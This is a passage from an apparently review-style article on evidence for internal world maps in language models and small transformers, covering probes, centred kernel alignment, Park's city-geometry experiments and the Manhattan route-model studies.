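Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, offers a way to tell these apart. In the philosophical theory the paper applies, an internal structure represents an external one partly because relations among its elements mirror relations among the things outside. RSA and probes test for this kind of match. But matches are easy to find, since almost any structure matches something. For a match to count as representation, the system has to use it, and the match has to explain why the system succeeds at a task. In a rat's brain, cells that respond to adjacent places tend to be active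 together, and several models of route planning propose that the animal uses these links to find the shortest way to a goal.

Williams also describes a rival explanation that fits the city results closely. Activation distances might match the Earth only because both match a third structure, the statistics of language, and that third structure might be what explains the model's behaviour. The paper treats real representation of the world as a live possibility for models trained only on text, to be decided by evidence about use. (It describes Gurnee and Tegmark as having trained the language models on a special dataset of places. In fact they trained only the probes.)

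Ernest Davis, whom Marcus quotes, proposed a test of whether Llama-2 uses the positions that a probe reads from it. The probe's map put a number of North American cities in the Atlantic. Davis suggested asking the model for the distance from one of these cities to a correctly placed city, and bet "very long odds" that the answer would not match the misplaced position. A match would be good evidence that the model calculates with the positions the probe reads, but a mismatch would be weaker evidence against this, because the error might lie in the probe's conversion to degrees and not in the model. Bhandari and colleagues collected stated distances from LLaMA-13B for 93 cities, but did not compare the errors in those distances with errors in the model's activations.

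## Transformers trained only on geometric questions about cities

Ordinary text mixes a city's location with its country, language and reputation, so it is hard to say how much location information a model's activations should contain. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, avoids this problem by training small transformers from scratch on geometric questions about real cities instead of ordinary text. The training data never include a city's position, but Park knows the true map and can compare the activations with it.

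### Cities without names

The map contains 5,075 cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. Park multiplies each longitude and latitude by ten and treats the results as positions on a flat plane, so a distance of 769 means 76.9 degrees. This avoids spherical geometry, although it puts Fiji and Samoa, which are near each other, at opposite ends of the map.

Each city's name is a random number between 0 and 9999. A typical training example is "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769", which the model reads one character at a time. The numbers give no hint of location, unlike a real name ending in "-zhou", which suggests a city in China. Park also picks the cities in each example at random, so how often two cities appear together is unrelated to their distance. The standard word-vector models that Avery and colleagues tested performed mostly at chance under that condition. A transformer can do better because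 it learns to predict the answer after the equals sign.

There are seven tasks. Moving the whole map would leave every answer the same, and the third column of the table lists other changes that would too.

| Task | Answer | Changes that leave the answers the same | Shape of the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between two cities | Number | Rotation, reflection | Threads |
| Perimeter around several cities | Number | Rotation, reflection | Two-dimensional sheet |
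| Angle formed by three cities | 0–180 degrees | Rotation, reflection, enlargement | Two-dimensional sheet |
| Area of a triangle | Number | Any stretch or shear that preserves area | Arcs |
| Compass direction between two cities | One of eight | Enlargement | Separate local clusters |
| Whether a city lies inside the outline of others | True or false | Any stretch or shear | Diffuse cloud |
| Whether two line segments cross | True or false | Any stretch or shear | Not learned alone |

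A model trained only on triangle areas could, for example, store a map that is twice as wide and half as tall. It would still get every area right, and a linear probe would still recover the true coordinates exactly. But two cities 100 units apart from east to west would be 200 apart on the stored map, and two that are 100 apart from north to south would be 50 apart.

The transformers follow the design of Qwen2, an Alibaba language model, but have only six layers and 128 numbers per activation. Park generated a million examples for each task and trained every model on 42 million examples, counting repeats, so a single-task model goes through its data 42 times and a seven-task model six times. A million distance questions cover at most 8% of the 12.9 million pairs of cities. But each city appears in about 394 questions, and distances to a few known points are enough to determine its position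 on a plane.

Park represented each city as a vector of 256 entries by joining the activations for the last digit of its number and for the character after it, usually taken after the fifth layer. Park left out cities whose numbers start with zero because they formed clusters of their own, which shows that spelling affected the distances even though the names were random. Park suspects these cities clustered because numerical answers never start with a zero.

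### The same positions in different shapes

Park trained linear probes on 3,250 cities and tested them on 1,250 others. The probes recovered the coordinates with an R² of nearly 1.0 for every task except crossing, which the transformers couldn't learn on its own. The six other tasks produced very different arrangements of the same cities, as the last column of the table shows. That column describes plots of the first principal components, but the arrangements were fairly consistent across three random starting points.

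The shapes formed early. They were essentially fixed after about 15% of the training, while accuracy on the questions continued to improve.

To compare the arrangements numerically, Park used centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each model, this method takes the inner products between all pairs of activations and double-centres the table. Calling the resulting tables K and L for two models,

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

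Each table is the matrix B from classical MDS, so CKA is closely related to RSA. CKA is 1 if the distances in one model are proportional to those in the other, and close to 0 if the two arrangements are unrelated.

CKA between models trained on different single tasks was as low as 0.48, even with crossing excluded. The distance models were the least similar to the others, which Park had not expected. This is surprising because distances determine the map more completely than angles or areas do. The information needed for a task evidently doesn't determine how a transformer will arrange the cities. Training on distances also doesn't guarantee that the activations will look like a map, since later layers can calculate a distance from positions stored in another form.

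Park compared the models with one another, not with the true map. But because CKA is the cosine of an angle between two tables, the CKA between two models limits how well both can match the map. If it is 0.48, at least one model's CKA with the map must be 0.86 or less, and could be much lower. Coordinates could be read almost perfectly from both models, so a weak match in raw distances need not mean that they lack location information.

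### Training on several tasks

Training on two tasks made the arrangements much more alike. CKA was above 0.84 between all models trained on different pairs of tasks, and at least 0.89 between models trained on the same pair from different starting points. The similarity did not depend on shared tasks. When Park compared only models with no task in common, the average CKA still rose from one task to two, then levelled off at about 0.85 in layers 4 to 6.

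The models all learned the same city numbers, which could make them similar for reasons unrelated to the map. The shared numbers probably contributed little, because the failed crossing models used them too and had a CKA close to zero with the other models.

Park regards the convergence as partial support for an idea from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), which proposes that models trained on more data and more tasks move towards one shared representation of the world because fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. For example, a map can be stretched without changing its areas or enlarged without changing its angles, but only rotation, reflection and shifts preserve both. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel showed in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* that systems that solve many classification tasks optimally must represent the underlying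 factors along roughly perpendicular directions.

This can't be the whole explanation, because distance questions allow no more freedom than area and angle questions together, yet the distance models were the outliers. The two-task models also trained on two million different examples instead of one million, though the total amount of training was the same. Training a single-task model on two million different examples would show how much of the convergence comes from the variety of tasks.

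Crossing became learnable when Park combined it with any other task, presumably because the other task gave the model usable positions. A model trained on all seven tasks learned them all, and its first principal components looked like a world map without any probe. According to *Multi-Task Pretraining Drives Representational Convergence*, an abstract about the same setup, all the models contain linear maps, but training on several tasks makes these maps larger until they dominate the principal components.

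In the earlier example of four cities and their ports, the CKA between the activations and the true positions is 0.05. Multiplying the position entry by ten raises the CKA to 0.98, although a linear probe recovers the positions perfectly in both cases.

### Adding Atlantis

Park then tested whether the seven-task model could add new cities to its map. The 100 invented cities of "Atlantis" are scattered around a point in the Atlantic at 35° N, 35° W. Park trained the model further on 100,000 questions from a single task, each involving at least one Atlantis city, mixed with 20,000 of the original examples to prevent forgetting. The mix also included 256 questions from each task about ordinary cities. Park then checked whether the model could answer the other six kinds of question about Atlantis.

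For tasks with numerical answers, the score was

log(e₀/e) / log(e₀/e*)

where e₀ and e are the errors on Atlantis questions before and after the extra training, and e* is the usual error for ordinary cities. If the error fell from 1,000 to 100 and the usual error was 10, the score would be 0.5.

Training on angle questions improved performance on all the other tasks. After training on distance questions, the model could use the Atlantis cities only for distances. Park then trained models on all 21 pairs of tasks, expecting each pair to match the better of its two tasks alone. Every pair that fell clearly short included distance. In those models, a probe trained on 4,000 ordinary cities misplaced the Atlantis cities by nearly ten times as much as in models trained without distance questions.

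A model trained with the Atlantis cities from the beginning placed them as accurately as any others, so their location wasn't the problem. Distance questions also did harm in a model with about four times as many parameters, so model size wasn't the main cause either. Park suggests that tasks whose single-task models have a low CKA with the others will generally cause this kind of trouble. Only one of the seven tasks fits that description, so the evidence for a general rule is weak, and Park describes the findings as correlational.

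The Atlantis result also shows that a probe can fail to recover information the model has encoded. After training on distances, the model could answer distance questions about Atlantis, so it must have encoded something about where those cities are. But the probe had learned its directions from other cities and couldn't recover their locations. A similar problem could partly explain the poor scores Barenholtz found for held-out continents.

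### What doesn't carry over to text

In Park's experiments, cities have no properties except their positions, and every correct answer depends on those positions. Text about Paris is mostly about things other than its location. Training on text is therefore less likely to make location dominate a model's activations, and the map in the seven-task model's principal components cannot be used to predict raw distances in Llama-2.

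Park's training data also lacks the influences that complicate the results from text. The cities don't belong to countries, share names or differ in how often people write about them. Neighbouring cities don't appear together more often than distant ones, so the maps can't come from the co-occurrence pattern that Karkada and colleagues analysed. The models are tiny, as Park acknowledges, with activations about one-thirtieth the size of those in Llama-2-7B.

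Results from these transformers do raise the possibility that Chen and colleagues' average τ of 0.2 for countries reflects an unusual arrangement rather than a lack of geographic information. Only tests on the same text-trained model can settle that.

### A street map learned from taxi rides

Both kinds of test exist for a transformer trained on routes through Manhattan. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) represents the island's streets as a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links. Each training sequence gives an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions such as "N NW NE". The best model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 91 million random walks.

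Vafa and colleagues' model chose a legal next turn almost every time, but they concluded that it had not recovered the street map. When they reconstructed a map from the model's routes, it contained streets with impossible orientations and others that would need flyovers. Their compression test takes two partial routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination, and checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both. It should, because the valid continuations are identical, but it passed only half the time.

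In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the same model's activations and reached a different conclusion, finding what they call a highly faithful internal map.

| Measure | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Legal next turn | Vafa and colleagues | about 100% |
| Current intersection read by a linear probe | Vafa and colleagues | 99% |
| Compression | Vafa and colleagues | 0.50 |
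| Valid routes with random detours at 75% of turns | Vafa and colleagues | 74% |
| Valid routes with the model's least preferred legal turns forced at 75% of turns | Vafa and colleagues | 51% |
| Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy | Beckmann and colleagues | 99.6% |
| Next intersection along a street read by a probe | Beckmann and colleagues | 89.2% |
| Intersections where editing the position usually changes the next turn correctly | Beckmann and colleagues | 94.0% |

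Both studies find that the model encodes its current position, but they interpret its mistakes differently. Vafa and colleagues count a map as recovered only if the model accepts all legal routes and no others, and the model still fails that test. Beckmann and colleagues argue that the map is sound but that the model sometimes loses track of its position, mostly on long routes that are still far from their destination. Such states made up 5.4% of those in the reconstruction test but led to 57.4% of the routes that left the street network.

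They checked this explanation against the compression test. In all 146 pairs of routes they inspected, including the 94 that failed, the activations encoded the correct shared intersection at the point where the routes met. Moving the destination farther away while keeping the routes unchanged reduced the score from 0.983 to 0.167, so the test partly measures how difficult the rest of the journey is. Continually strengthening the correct position in the activations raised compression from 0.524 to 0.691, which supports their explanation, but many pairs still failed.

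The model also uses some of this information to navigate. Beckmann and colleagues found a "goal compass", a pair of directions in activation space that encodes the bearing from the current intersection to the destination. When they removed it, the share of routes that reached destinations 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%, although more than 99% of the turns remained legal. This is evidence that the model uses a spatial relation between two places, in this case bearing rather than distance. The experiments on GPT-Neo could not provide such evidence.

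As in Park's experiments, the training data made a large difference. A model of the same size trained on approximately shortest routes identified 17.1% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy, compared with 99.6% for the model trained on random walks. The shortest-route model processed more tokens, about 8.4 billion against 4.7 billion, but they came from a smaller set of routes repeated five times.

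The training objective may matter too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) trained smaller models on the random walks and had some of them also predict their own next activation. The added objective raised compression from 0.65 to 0.71 and success with random detours from 85% to 95%. Beckmann and colleagues tested the released models and found lower compression scores (0.523 and 0.556), but the added objective improved the reading of streets from 81.9% to 94.8%.

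The large random-walk model also shows the contrast between coordinates and distances. A linear probe on its average activation for each intersection predicted latitude and longitude with an R² of 0.988 on held-out intersections. (An untrained network scored 0.534 and 0.474, probably because nearby intersections occur in similar routes and so have similar average activations even without training.) But the activations are arranged more by which turns are legal than by location. Beckmann and colleagues sorted them into 104 clusters and compared these with groups based on legal turns and on position, using a score that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groups. The score was 0.574 for legal turns and 0.192 for position.

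Among pairs of intersections with the same legal turns, the average cosine similarity was 0.290 for the closest fifth on the map and 0.213 for the farthest fifth. The cosine distance between the near pairs is only about 10% smaller than between the far pairs. These measurements come from layer 18, while the best coordinate score comes from layer 6, so they describe different activations.
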